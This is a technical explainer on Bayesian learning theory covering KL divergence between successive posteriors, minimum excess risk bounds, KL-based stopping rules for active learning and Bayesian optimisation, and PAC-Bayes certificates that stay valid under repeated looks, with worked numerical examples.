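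The one-step KL divergences add up to the final posterior's divergence from the prior only on average. If the coin lands heads and then tails, the one-step divergences are 0.368 and 0.511, but the posterior is back at the prior, so its divergence from the prior is zero. Averaged over all pairs of flips, the sum of the one-step divergences and the final posterior's divergence from the prior are both 0.514.

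With independent examples, the expected steps never grow. More data cannot worsen the best possible forecast on average, while the loss of someone who knows W stays the same. The excess loss after n examples is therefore at most the average of the first n steps:

I(W;Zₙ₊₁|Z₁…Zₙ) ≤ I(W;Z₁…Zₙ)/n.

Xu and Raginsky prove this for labels as well. In the Gaussian example, the total after 100 observations is ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats, an average of 0.023 per observation. The excess loss at that point is 0.0049, so the running average is almost five times too high. This is because it includes the larger losses from the early steps, the first ten of which account for more than half the total.

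The chain rule also holds for dependent data, but the steps can then grow. If an instrument is switched off for the first 50 readings, the first 50 steps are zero and the 51st is 0.347 nats.

### Finite and countable classes

If the prior covers only finitely many models, the total expected divergence between successive posteriors cannot exceed the prior's entropy. *On Experiments* (2025) derives this by scoring guesses about the parameter with log loss. The best average loss without data is the prior's entropy. Data lower it by exactly the mutual information, and it cannot fall below zero. For 1,000 equally likely models, the entropy is ln 1000 = 6.9 nats. The expected divergences must therefore approach zero, and after 1,000 examples the expected excess loss is at most 6.9/1000 = 0.0069 nats.

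A related bound holds for a fixed true model, without averaging over the prior. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018) considers predictors that mix countably many models. It expresses the total excess loss as the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true model's probability for the whole sample to the mixture's. The mixture's probability is at least the true model's probability times its prior weight π(W), so the total excess loss is at most ln(1/π(W)). If the true model has a prior weight of one in a million, the total is at most about 13.8 nats, however many examples there are. This bound holds even when the prior has infinite entropy.

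### Smooth parameters

With d continuous parameters, the total has no finite limit, because more data always determine the parameters more precisely. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, showed that the total for a fixed true parameter is (d/2) ln n plus a constant. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, proved a comparable result for dependent data whose distribution may change over time.

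The growth of the total also determines the size of each step. Doubling the data from n to 2n adds (d/2) ln 2 nats over n steps, so each step is close to d/(2n). Dividing the total by n would give (d ln n)/(2n), which is too high by a factor of ln n.

Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, gives the average of the constant over the prior:

−(d/2) ln(2πe) + E[ ½ ln det J(W) − ln π(W) ],

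where J is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply one observation distinguishes nearby parameter values. The result requires an identifiable, smooth model and a prior confined to a bounded region. In the Gaussian example the prior is unbounded, but the formula still works and the constant is zero.

The prior affects the total much more than it affects the later steps. If the prior variance in the Gaussian example were 100 instead of 1, the total after 100 observations would rise from 2.31 to 4.61 nats, but the next step would rise only from 0.0049 to 0.0050. A large divergence from a vague prior therefore does not mean there is much left to learn.

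Banerjee also analyses Gaussian models with infinitely many parameters, in which information can grow faster than ln n. If each observation measures every parameter with noise of variance 1, and the jth parameter has prior variance 1/j², the total information grows like √n and the steps shrink only like 1/√n. The table shows the expected one-step KL, in nats, for three models.

| Examples seen | Two possible coins | Gaussian example | Infinitely many parameters |
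|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.347 | 0.651 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0435 | 0.219 |
| 100 | below 10⁻²² | 0.0049 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.0005 | 0.025 |

Halving the steps takes about twice as much data in the Gaussian example and about four times as much in the infinite model.

### Excess risk under other losses

Log loss suits a learner that reports probabilities, but many learners have to give a single answer. Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, considers the smallest average loss achievable for a known distribution of outcomes. This is the entropy under log loss, the variance under squared error, and one minus the probability of the most likely outcome under zero-one loss (the error rate). Xu and Raginsky's minimum excess risk is the smallest average loss achievable given only the data, minus the smallest achievable given W.

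For log loss, the minimum excess risk is exactly Iₙ = I(W;Y|X,Z₁…Zₙ), the information the next label gives about W. For other losses, Iₙ can still be used to bound it from above. Xu proves that the minimum expected losses under two distributions P and Q differ by at most √(2σ²·KL(P‖Q)) when the relevant losses are sub-Gaussian with variance parameter σ². If P is the true model's predictive distribution and Q is the posterior predictive distribution, the average KL divergence between them is Iₙ. Since the square root is concave, the minimum excess risk is then at most √(2σ²Iₙ).

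The table lists Xu and Raginsky's results. The last column uses Iₙ of about 49/20,000 = 0.0025, its value at n = 10,000 if the running classifier were a well-specified Bayesian model with 49 well-determined parameters.

| Loss | Limit on the minimum excess risk | Rate | Value at Iₙ = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Iₙ (exact) | d/2n | 0.0025 |
| Squared error, outcomes between −b and b | 2b²Iₙ | b²d/n | 0.005 for b = 1 |
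| Zero-one loss | √(Iₙ/2) | ½√(d/n) | 0.035 |
| Sub-Gaussian loss | √(2σ²Iₙ) | σ√(d/n) | 0.035 for σ = ½ |
| Loss between 0 and b, where X and W determine the label | bIₙ/ln 2 | order bd/n, with d the VC dimension | 0.0036 for b = 1 |

Under these assumptions, the best error rate achievable from the classifier's data would be within 0.035 of the error rate with known parameters.

For the coins, the zero-one limit is close to the actual excess error before any flips but much looser after ten. Before any flips, a forecaster has an error rate of 0.5 and someone who knows the coin has 0.1, so the excess is 0.4, and the limit is 0.43. After ten flips, the excess is 0.0007 and the limit is 0.02. For coins that land heads with probability 0.51 or 0.49, the initial excess and the limit are both 0.01. Iₙ is only 0.0002 for these nearly fair coins, which shows that no constant multiple of Iₙ could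 replace the square root in general.

The rate in n might still be faster than √(d/n). In *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, Hafez-Kolahi, Moniri and colleagues (2021) left open which conditions guarantee a rate of 1/n for bounded losses in general. They also derived lower bounds from the idea that a learner cannot locate W more precisely than its data allow. In the Gaussian example, a message that carries R nats about W leaves a mean squared error of at least exp(−2R). With R = ½ ln 101, this equals 1/101, the posterior variance at n = 100. For linear regression with squared error, their lower bound shrinks like d/n, the same rate as the upper bound for bounded outcomes.

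When the input and W determine the label, the faster rate holds for any bounded loss. A threshold classifier can label n examples in only n + 1 ways, so the labels carry at most ln(n + 1) nats about the threshold, however many thresholds the prior covers. At n = 1,000 this is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits. The error rate is at most half the information per example in bits, or 0.005. (Xu and Raginsky state the factor of one half with natural logarithms, but it requires bits.) Livni and Moran proved that PAC-Bayes bounds can fail for thresholds, but their result lets an adversary choose the distribution, whereas here the true threshold comes from a prior that the learner knows.

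The one-step KL can also overstate how much an update matters for a particular loss. Suppose each outcome is an unknown scale W times noise with mean zero. The best prediction under squared error is 0 whatever W is, so the minimum excess risk is zero from the start, even though the learner's posterior for W keeps changing. The loss may still be large, because excess risk excludes the loss that remains when W is known.

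Xu and Raginsky's other method bounds the excess risk by how accurately W can be estimated from the data. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the excess log loss is at most the mean squared error in estimating the regression function, divided by σ². In the Gaussian example this bound is 0.0099, twice the exact value. The method helps with networks in which many weight settings compute the same function, because the data need only determine the function. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) replaces mutual information with other measures, such as Rényi divergence, in a broader problem that compares predictions from complete and degraded observations.

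### Two quantities written I(W;·)

The average gap and the minimum excess risk both have upper bounds of the form √(2σ²·information/n), and papers often write the information as I(W;·) in both. In the bound on the average gap, W is the learner's output, and the information measures how much that output depends on the particular sample. In the bound on the minimum excess risk, W is the true parameter, and the information measures how much the sample reveals about it.

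The two are related. Let W′ be a model drawn from the Bayes posterior. Given the data, W′ and the truth W have the same distribution, so I(W′;Z₁…Zₙ) equals I(W;Z₁…Zₙ) when the truth varies according to the prior. The chain rule then gives

I(W′;Z₁…Zₙ) = I(W′;W) + I(W′;Z₁…Zₙ|W).

The last term is calculated with the truth fixed, so it is the information that appears in the bounds on the gap, averaged over truths. In the Gaussian example at n = 100, the total of 2.31 nats consists of 1.96 nats that the drawn model shares with the truth and 0.34 nats from noise in the sample.

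| | Bounds on the average gap | Bounds on excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of W | the model that the learner outputs | the true parameter |
| What the information depends on | the learning method and the true distribution | the prior and the model |
| Gaussian example, n = 100 | 0.34 nats | 2.31 nats |
| As n grows | levels off at 0.35 | grows like ½ ln n |
| If the learner outputs the posterior mean | infinite | 2.31 nats |

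The last row adapts an example from Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues. Reporting the exact posterior mean does not change what the sample reveals about the truth. A large value also means something different in each column. It loosens the guarantee in the bounds on the gap, but in the bounds on excess risk it may only mean that the learner started with a vague prior and has already learned a lot.

Jeon and Van Roy argue for putting a prior on the truth because bounds that hold for every data distribution cannot exploit the structure of real problems. Standard capacity measures such as the VC dimension, for example, give the same bound whether the labels depend on one input or on all of them. But with a prior on the truth, the identity holds only on average over truths drawn from that prior. In the Gaussian example, suppose the true mean is 10, far outside the N(0,1) prior's plausible range. After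 100 observations, the average one-step KL is 0.0050, almost the same as before, but the posterior predictive's excess loss is 0.0097, about twice the KL.

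## Stopping when successive posteriors stop moving

In many problems, unlabelled inputs are plentiful but labels are slow or expensive to obtain. Hino (2020), in *Active Learning*, gives the example of plant breeding, where testing one combination of fertiliser and watering can take months or years. Active learning aims to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which inputs to label. The learner starts with a few labelled examples, picks the input expected to be most informative (often the one with the most uncertain prediction), obtains its label, updates the posterior and repeats.

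Labelling should stop once another label is no longer worth its cost. That point has to be found without a test set, because labelling one would use up the money that stopping early is meant to save. Most learners stop when a fixed budget runs out. Hino points out that the learner may have had enough data well before then, and that the budget does not show how much improvement is still possible.

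PAC-Bayes certificates require independent examples from one distribution, so they don't apply to an active learner, which picks inputs because they are unusual. Ishibashi and Hino therefore developed stopping rules that compare the posterior before and after each new label.

### The 2020 bound and its constant

Let "old" be the posterior before the new example and "new" the posterior after it. The change-of-measure inequality holds for any function of the model, so it can be applied to the expected risk L(w) itself. Subtracting the new posterior's risk from both sides gives

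E_old[L] − E_new[L] ≤ KL(old‖new) + { ln E_new[exp L] − E_new[L] }.

The left side is the fall in expected risk that the new example brings. The term in braces is the amount by which Jensen's inequality falls short of equality. For a loss between a and b, Ishibashi and Hino limit it to

C = 2 ln( (eᵃ + eᵇ)/2 ) − a − b,

which gives the 0.24 mentioned earlier when the loss lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma would give (b − a)²/8, or 0.125, but that does not shrink with more data either. In the Gaussian example at n = 100, KL(old‖new) averages 0.0050, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the bound would be 0.245, nearly all of it from the constant.

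The derivation involves no sampling, so the bound holds even if the examples are not independent, however the learner chose its inputs. But it limits only how far the risk can fall. If the new example makes the predictor worse, the left side is negative and the bound does not limit how much the risk rises.

### From the bound to a stopping rule

Ishibashi and Hino applied the bound to Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The divergence between two such distributions can be infinite. If both posteriors come from the same prior, however, it equals the divergence between their distributions at the inputs observed so far, which is finite. Let u be the old posterior variance at the new input divided by the noise variance, and let ε be the difference between the new label and its predicted value,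 in noise standard deviations. Then

KL(old‖new) = ½[ u − ln(1 + u) + ε²·u/(1 + u) ].

If the old variance equals the noise variance (u = 1) and the label is one standard deviation from its predicted value, the divergence is 0.40 nats. With u = 0.01 and the same ε, it is 0.005. The Gaussian example is the special case u = 1/(n+1). The calculation takes almost no time, because the learner has already computed the mean and variance at the new input. The formula requires the prior to stay fixed, so it does not strictly cover a learner that re-estimates the prior's smoothness or the noise level as data arrive.

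Because the bound can never fall below C, comparing it with a small threshold would not work. Ishibashi and Hino instead look for a trend in the sequence of bounds, using the Wald–Wolfowitz runs test:

1. After each label, compute the bound and add it to the list of earlier values.
2. Mark each value in the list 1 if it is at least the median and 0 if it is below.
3. Count the runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same mark.
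4. Stop when the number of runs is consistent with a random order.

If ten of the 20 values are marked 1 and ten are marked 0, a random order gives 11 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the values are still falling steadily, the marks are ten 1s followed by ten 0s. That makes two runs, about four standard deviations below the average, so the learner continues. If there are nine runs, it stops.

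Adding a constant to every value raises the median by the same amount and leaves the marks unchanged, so C has no effect on the decision to stop. That decision depends only on whether the KL sequence still has a trend. The theorem therefore does not limit how much the risk could still change once the learner stops. It does not cover these regression problems anyway, because log loss with normal noise has no upper bound and so no finite C exists.

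A failure to detect a trend is also weak evidence that the trend has ended. With only four values, a steady fall gives two runs and a random order gives three on average. This difference is not significant, so the rule needs a minimum number of steps. Noise in the labels can hide a trend for much longer. In the Gaussian example, the expected KL falls about a hundredfold over the first 100 observations. But the KL at each step also depends on how surprising the label is, and the sequence has about 45 runs on average, compared with 51 for a random order. The difference is 1.1 standard deviations, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss the trend in most samples.

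### Results on six datasets

Ishibashi and Hino tested the rule on one artificial dataset and five real ones, with 100 repetitions each. At each step, they labeled the input with the largest predictive variance. They defined the best stopping time as the first point at which the test loss reached a target. The target was the average loss of models trained on 100 random examples (50 for the artificial data), plus two standard deviations. They scored each rule by the number of labels between the best stopping time and the point at which the rule stopped.

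They compared their rule with four others. The first stopped when a PAC-Bayes bound fell below a threshold, the second used five-fold cross-validation on the labelled examples, and the third used the largest remaining predictive variance. The fourth, included as a reference, used the test set, which a real learner would not have.

| Dataset | Runs test | PAC-Bayes bound | Cross-validation | Largest variance | Test-set reference |
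|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2.4 | 10.2 | 32.8 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| Airfoil noise | 13.5 | 30.4 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Power plant | 27.9 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 2.1 |
| Protein | 17.3 | 54.2 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 0.1 |
| Concrete | 15.8 | 54.1 | 17.1 | 29.2 | 4.3 |
| Yacht | 16.3 | 44.7 | 17.7 | 24.8 | 15.5 |

Excluding the test-set reference, the runs test had the smallest average error on four of the six datasets. It beat the PAC-Bayes criterion by a large margin on every dataset, but it clearly beat cross-validation only on the artificial data. On the power plant, concrete and yacht data, the runs test and cross-validation differ by about 1.3 labels, and each average has a standard error of 1.3 to 2.3. On the real datasets, the runs test missed the best stopping time by 14 to 28 labels, which is a lot when the target corresponds to about 100 training examples.

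The setup favoured the competitors in one respect, because Ishibashi and Hino tuned their thresholds on the airfoil data, while the runs test needs only a significance level. All the methods benefited from Gaussian process settings that came from the complete training data.

For a Gaussian process, the expected value of KL(new‖old) after one more label is ½ ln(1 + u), where u is the predictive variance of the function at that input divided by the noise variance. Stopping when the largest variance is small is therefore the same as stopping when the most informative remaining label has a small expected KL. The largest-variance rule does not depend on the observed labels, so it is less noisy than a rule based on the actual KL, but it does not react when the labels contradict the model.

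### A bound that reaches zero

The constant C arises because the derivation uses the expected risk without rescaling it. For any s > 0, the same steps with sL(w) in place of L(w) give

E_old[L] − E_new[L] ≤ (1/s)·( KL(old‖new) + ln E_new[exp(sL)] − s·E_new[L] ).

As s shrinks, the last two terms together shrink like s², so a small KL allows a small bound. By Hoeffding's lemma, those two terms are at most s²(b − a)²/8. Setting s = √(8·KL)/(b − a) then gives

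E_old[L] − E_new[L] ≤ (b − a)·√( KL/2 ).

This is the general form of Pinsker's inequality. The learner can choose s after seeing the KL because the inequality always holds, not just with high probability, whereas the λ in Catoni's bound has to be fixed in advance. The inequality also holds with KL(new‖old), and it bounds increases in the risk as well as decreases.

Ishibashi and Hino (2021), in *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability*, used a different inequality at the last step. It limits the two terms to (v/(b − a)²)·φ(s(b − a)), where φ(x) = eˣ − x − 1. For a loss whose minimum is zero, v is any upper limit on the average of L(w)² under the new posterior. Their main theorem takes the largest value v can need, (b − a)². Finding the best s then means solving an equation of the form W·e^W = y, whose solution is called the Lambert W function, and the bound becomes

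E_old[L] − E_new[L] ≤ (b − a)·( exp( W((KL − 1)/e) + 1 ) − 1 ).

When the KL is zero, W(−1/e) = −1, so the exponent and the bound are both zero. Hino's survey had already pointed out that the 2020 bound cannot fall below its constant and gave the general form with v as a remedy.

For this choice of v, the Lambert W bound is always looser than Pinsker's. The function φ(x) is at least x²/2, which is four times the x²/8 from Hoeffding's lemma, so for small KL the Lambert W bound is about twice Pinsker's. The table shows the bounds for a loss between 0 and 1. In the last column, the root-mean-square expected risk under the new posterior is 0.05, so v = 0.0025.

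| KL in nats | 2020 bound | Lambert W | Pinsker | Lambert W with v = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.047 |
| 0.0049 | 0.245 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.0064 |
| 0.0005 | 0.241 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.0017 |

In the Gaussian example, the one-step KL at n = 100 is 0.0049. At that value, the Lambert W bound is about 10% of the loss range and Pinsker's bound is about 5%.

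The form with v can be much tighter. When the KL is small, it is close to √(2v·KL), which is below Pinsker's bound if v is less than about a quarter of the squared loss range. For error rates, this means a root-mean-square risk below about one half, which most classifiers satisfy. But the learner cannot measure the risk, and it needs an upper limit on it to use this form. A PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.107 would justify v = 0.107, since a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, and would reduce the bound at a KL of 0.0049 from 0.049 to 0.034. But an active learner's examples do not satisfy the assumptions of such a certificate, so it would need a separate random sample.

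Even Pinsker's bound is far larger than the changes it limits. In the Gaussian example at n = 100, one more observation typically moves the randomised predictor's expected risk by about 0.001 nats up or down, and lowers it by 0.0001 on average. Suppose a label is worth its price only if it lowers the error rate by at least 0.0001. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the next label will lower it by less than that only when the KL is below 0.00000002. In a one-parameter model, where the one-step KL is about 1/(2n), this takes about 25 million observations. The bound therefore works better as a signal than as a way to compare a label's value directly with its price.

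### The error ratio

The 2021 rule uses the bound to decide when to stop. After each label, the learner computes the Lambert W expression for both directions of the KL and adds the two values to get r_t. It divides r_t by a reference value from early in the run and stops when this "error ratio" falls below a threshold λ between 0 and 1. The division cancels the loss range b − a, which a learner often does not know. A ratio below λ guarantees that the last example changed the expected risk by at most λ times the reference value times the loss range. If the reference value is 0.5 and λ is 0.05, that is 2.5% of the range.

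In principle the reference value is r₁, from the first update, but r₁ can be so large that the learner would stop almost immediately. For every model except neural networks, Ishibashi and Hino therefore collect at least ten labels and use the smallest r_t from those updates.

The learner stops the first time the ratio falls below the threshold, so one label that matches its prediction can end the run. At n = 100 in the Gaussian example, r_t is about 0.20 for an average-sized step, but 0.014 for an observation exactly at the posterior mean. Requiring several small steps in a row would reduce the risk of stopping because of a single label.

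Ishibashi and Hino also give a probabilistic version, which assumes that a random new example would lower the expected risk on average. If the error ratio is below 0.74η, then with 95% confidence the risk after the chosen example differs from the average risk after a random one by at most the product of η, the reference value and the loss range. The proof applies Hoeffding's lemma with a range of r_t, but the lemma requires a range known before the new label arrives, and r_t depends on that label. The guarantee therefore needs an extra condition, such as a bound on r_t that holds for every possible label.

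### Results for four types of model

The 2021 experiments covered Bayesian ridge regression and Gaussian process regression on four datasets, Bayesian logistic regression on three, and neural networks on the MNIST digits. The networks used dropout, which approximates a posterior by randomly switching off parts of the network. Ishibashi and Hino measured the correlation between the error ratio and the average test loss at the steps where the ratio reached a new low, since only those steps can trigger a stop. The correlation was above 0.9 in every case but one.

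This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two quantities that both fall smoothly tend to correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. For example, 1/n and 1/√n have a correlation of 0.94 over the first 100 steps. A rule that only counted labels could score as well. A stronger test is whether one threshold works on new datasets, and the results of that test depended on the model.

| Model | Thresholds tried | Behaviour |
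|---|---|---|
| Bayesian ridge regression | 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 | stopped at about the same stage of learning on all four datasets |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 | stopped at about the same stage of learning on all four datasets |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | best threshold differed between datasets |
| Dropout neural network | 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 | stopped at 0.2, never at 0.15 or 0.1 |

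Suitable thresholds for logistic regression are about ten times those for ridge regression, so dividing by a reference value does not make the ratio comparable across model types. Someone using a new type of model would have to find a threshold on other, fully labelled data.

For the dropout networks, the ratio levelled off near 0.2. Ishibashi and Hino had no exact formula for the KL here, so they used an upper bound that grows with the squared distance between the weights of successive networks. The ratio probably did not approach zero because many weight settings compute nearly the same function, so retraining can move the weights a good deal while barely changing the predictions. The theorem guarantees a zero bound when the KL is zero, but the KL estimate did not go to zero in this case.

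The one correlation below 0.9 came from logistic regression on HTRU2, a set of candidate pulsars from a radio telescope survey. The test loss fell at first, then rose later in the run. Schohn and Cohn described this pattern in 2000 and called it "less is more". The error ratio kept falling because it bounds the size of each change in risk, not its direction. Ishibashi and Hino note that the ratio still followed the loss until the loss began to rise.

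### Tests by other researchers

*Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues, 2021), the largest independent comparison of stopping rules, tested 13 rules with three types of classifier on nine datasets. It excluded both of Ishibashi and Hino's rules because they require a Bayesian model. The most similar rule it tested stops when successive classifiers give almost identical predictions on a fixed set of unlabelled inputs.

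They scored each rule by its total cost, (1 − accuracy) × cost per error × number of predictions, plus cost per label × number of labels. If a label costs 1 dollar, an error costs 10 cents, and the classifier will make 100,000 predictions, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 100 labels. If it will make only 1,000 predictions, the same point is worth one label. No rule can be best for both, and a threshold on the KL accounts for these prices only if someone sets it with them in mind.

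*Active Few-Shot Learning with FASL* (2022) uses a similar signal, the KL divergence between the label distributions predicted by successive text classifiers. Comparing predictions directly avoids the problem with network weights. The divergence is also more sensitive than a count of changed labels, because it changes when the classifier's confidence does. The system can combine this signal with several others to estimate how much of its final performance a classifier has reached.

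*Towards active learning* (2023), a materials science study, shows that the change between successive models can be small before sampling is complete. It models the energy of boundaries between crystal grains, which has sharp dips, called cusps, at certain angles. In one set of boundaries, the change stayed below the threshold for several rounds after the ninth, while sampling was still finding new cusps, and then rose again. The stopping rule therefore also requires that the number of cusps has stopped growing. With both conditions, sampling reached the same precision in far fewer rounds than the number previously picked by hand.

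*Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure and stops when the highest and lowest of its most recent estimates, for example the last three, differ by only a small percentage. Comparing several rounds guards against stopping because of a single uninformative label. The rule tracks only the failure probability, which is what the user wants to know, so changes in the posterior that do not affect that probability do not delay stopping.

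### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the lowest point of a function that takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate, such as the error of a neural network as a function of its training settings. It usually models the function with a Gaussian process and uses the posterior to choose where to evaluate next. The regret is the difference between the best value found so far and the true minimum.

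Ishibashi, Karasuyama and colleagues (2023), in *A stopping criterion for Bayesian optimization*, adapted the posterior-change approach to this problem, and used Pinsker's inequality in place of the Lambert W bound. They limit how much one evaluation can change the expected minimum of functions drawn from the posterior. The limit has two terms for changes at the best point found so far, plus

κ·√( KL(new‖old)/2 ),

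where κ is an upper limit on the regret that holds with high probability under the model. The search stops when the total falls below a threshold. They proved that, with high probability, the total converges to zero and the search therefore ends. The proof requires certain conditions, including a particular rule for choosing points and a fixed prior.

Since κ multiplies the KL term, either can make the product small. If κ is small, the search has found a nearly optimal point and should stop. If the KL is small but κ is not, the search stops because it is learning almost nothing, even though a much better point may exist. With κ = 2 and a KL of 0.0002, the product is 0.02, but the best value found could still be 2 above the minimum. Ishibashi and colleagues note that this can happen when a search explores too little and keeps evaluating the same promising region. They suggest restarting from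 a different point when it does.

Other stopping rules use the regret itself. *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) proposes stopping when, under the model, some point is within a chosen distance of the optimum with a chosen probability. *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) uses tighter limits on the regret at each step to provide this type of guarantee for a standard search method. A small change in the posterior does not satisfy either rule if large parts of the search space remain uncertain. Both rules still assume that the Gaussian process models the function reasonably well.

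Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* that regret-based rules have the opposite weakness, often continuing long after further evaluations have stopped being worth their cost. Their rule stops when no remaining point has an expected improvement larger than the cost of evaluating it. They prove that, with either of two matching ways of choosing points, the expected total of regret and costs is no worse than if the search had stopped after its first evaluation. That is a weak guarantee, but they believe it is the first of its kind for Bayesian optimisation. In their experiments, the rule usually matched or beat the alternatives.

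### Choosing experiments for information

Bayesian experimental design aims to learn a parameter, so the KL divergence measures the benefit directly, and the learner can compare it with a cost in nats. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) applies this to medical tests. Before each test, its system estimates the expected KL between the probabilities of disease before and after the result, and stops if this falls below a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The system was more accurate than baselines that always used three tests, and it ordered significantly fewer tests. The baselines also chose their tests differently, so the gain in accuracy may come from better test selection rather than the stopping rule.

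A rule that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Cheng and Huan (2025) proved in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* that, for a given way of choosing experiments, the best stopping rule compares the value of stopping now with the expected value of continuing, including all later experiments. They score a sequence of experiments by the sum of its one-step KLs minus its costs. On average, the one-step KLs add up to the final posterior's KL from the prior, even when the learner decides along the way when to stop.

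For some problems the one-step comparison is enough. In their simplest test, the parameter has a N(0,9) prior, and each experiment measures the parameter multiplied by a factor of up to three, with noise of variance 1. After k of the best experiments, the information is ½ ln(1 + 81k), or 2.20, 2.55, 2.75 and 2.89 nats for one to four experiments. If each experiment carries a penalty of 0.25 nats, it is best to stop after two, because the third would add only 0.20. The gains always shrink in this test, so once an experiment adds less than its penalty, every later one will too.

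In the hardest test, a moving sensor searches for the source of a contaminant, and each measurement limits where the sensor can go next. A learner that could take up to four measurements, with a penalty of 0.5 nats for each, had to decide where to move and when to stop. It settled on about 2.4 measurements when it was free to stop from the beginning of training, but when it had to continue during early training, it settled on slightly more than three and scored substantially higher.

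In one simulated search, a learner that was allowed to stop early did so after two measurements, with 0.44 nats of information. A learner that was not allowed to stop early took a third measurement and finished with 3.70 nats. The expected one-step KL never grows when examples are independent, but the sensor's measurements depend on one another, so a weak result can come just before a very informative one.

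## Checking a decision to stop

Someone who stops labelling because the posterior has almost stopped changing, or because a certificate has fallen below a target, can check that decision before relying on it. Some checks require only a record of how the learner worked, while others require fresh unlabelled inputs or a few new labels.

### Repeated looks at a bound

An ordinary PAC-Bayes certificate holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, because a learner that keeps recomputing it and stops when it looks good has many chances to be misled by an unrepresentative sample. For example, a classifier that guesses at random between two equally common classes has a true error rate of 0.5. The exact 95% binomial upper limit on its error falls below 0.5 in at most 5% of samples of any one size. But if a learner computes the limit after each of the first 20 examples and stops as soon as it is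 below 0.5, then in 9.9% of samples it wrongly certifies that the classifier beats chance. If the learner keeps checking indefinitely, it is certain to make this mistake eventually.

The final certificate looks the same whether or not the learner peeked, so finding the error requires a record of how the learner chose the sample size. Picking the best of several candidates causes a similar problem. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, ran the language model gpt-4.1-mini on school-level maths problems with 25 combinations of prompts and other settings. They computed a standard 95% upper limit on the error of the combination that looked best. The limit was below the error on held-out problems in 22.5% of random data splits.

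To repair the bound for repeated looks, the learner can allow a failure probability of δ/(n(n+1)) at each sample size n. These probabilities add up to δ, because 1/(n(n+1)) = 1/n − 1/(n+1). With probability at least 1 − δ, the kl form then holds for every n and every posterior at once:

kl( E_ρ[L̂] ‖ E_ρ[L] ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n·n(n+1)/δ) ) / n.

Li and Long prove this version, which allows any stopping rule because an inequality that holds for every pair of sample size and posterior also holds for the pair at which the learner stops. For the running classifier, the correction adds 18.4 nats to the 208.3 already in the numerator, raising the bound from 0.107 to 0.110. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) shows that the same method works for any PAC-Bayes bound.

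The repair loosens the certificate much more when the divergence is small. In one of Li and Long's experiments, the learner used 659 labelled problems to choose among four settings with equal prior weight. Choosing a setting added ln 4 = 1.4 nats to the bound's complexity term, while allowing for repeated looks added 13.0. The certificate was 0.109, and the error on held-out problems was 0.039.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

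A tighter method uses supermartingales. A supermartingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value is never more than the current one, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game. If the gambler starts with 1 unit and cannot go into debt, the probability of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). If the probability were higher, a gambler who quit on reaching 1/δ would have more wealth on average than the starting stake, which is impossible in such a game. Markov's inequality gives the same limit, but only for a single moment fixed in advance.

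Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, put Ville's inequality in place of Markov's in the usual derivation. For a fixed model w whose loss on example i is ℓᵢ, between 0 and 1, define

Nₙ(w) = exp( λ(L(w) − ℓ₁) + … + λ(L(w) − ℓₙ) − nλ²/8 ).

Each new example multiplies Nₙ(w) by exp(λ(L(w) − ℓ) − λ²/8), which averages at most 1 by Hoeffding's lemma. Nₙ(w) is therefore a supermartingale that starts at 1. So is its average over the prior, provided the prior does not depend on the data. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, this average stays below 1/δ at every sample size. The change-of-measure inequality with h = ln Nₙ(w) then gives, for all n and all posteriors,

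E_ρ[L] ≤ E_ρ[L̂] + λ/8 + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λn).

This is Catoni's bound with λ measured per example. For the classifier, λ = 0.403 gives 0.151 at n = 10,000, the same as before, so the bound also holds at all other sample sizes without being looser at this one. But it is tightest near the sample size for which the learner chose λ. With the same training error and divergence, the bound is 0.201 at n = 5,000, where a λ chosen for that size would give 0.192. With λ = 0.403, the bound cannot fall below 0.100, however many examples arrive.

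The kl form is harder to handle this way because it is not a product with one factor per example. Chugg and colleagues instead use a version of Ville's inequality that runs backwards in time, and they combine separate bounds for the sample sizes between successive powers of two. At n = 10,000, their bound divides by 8,192, the largest power of two below n.

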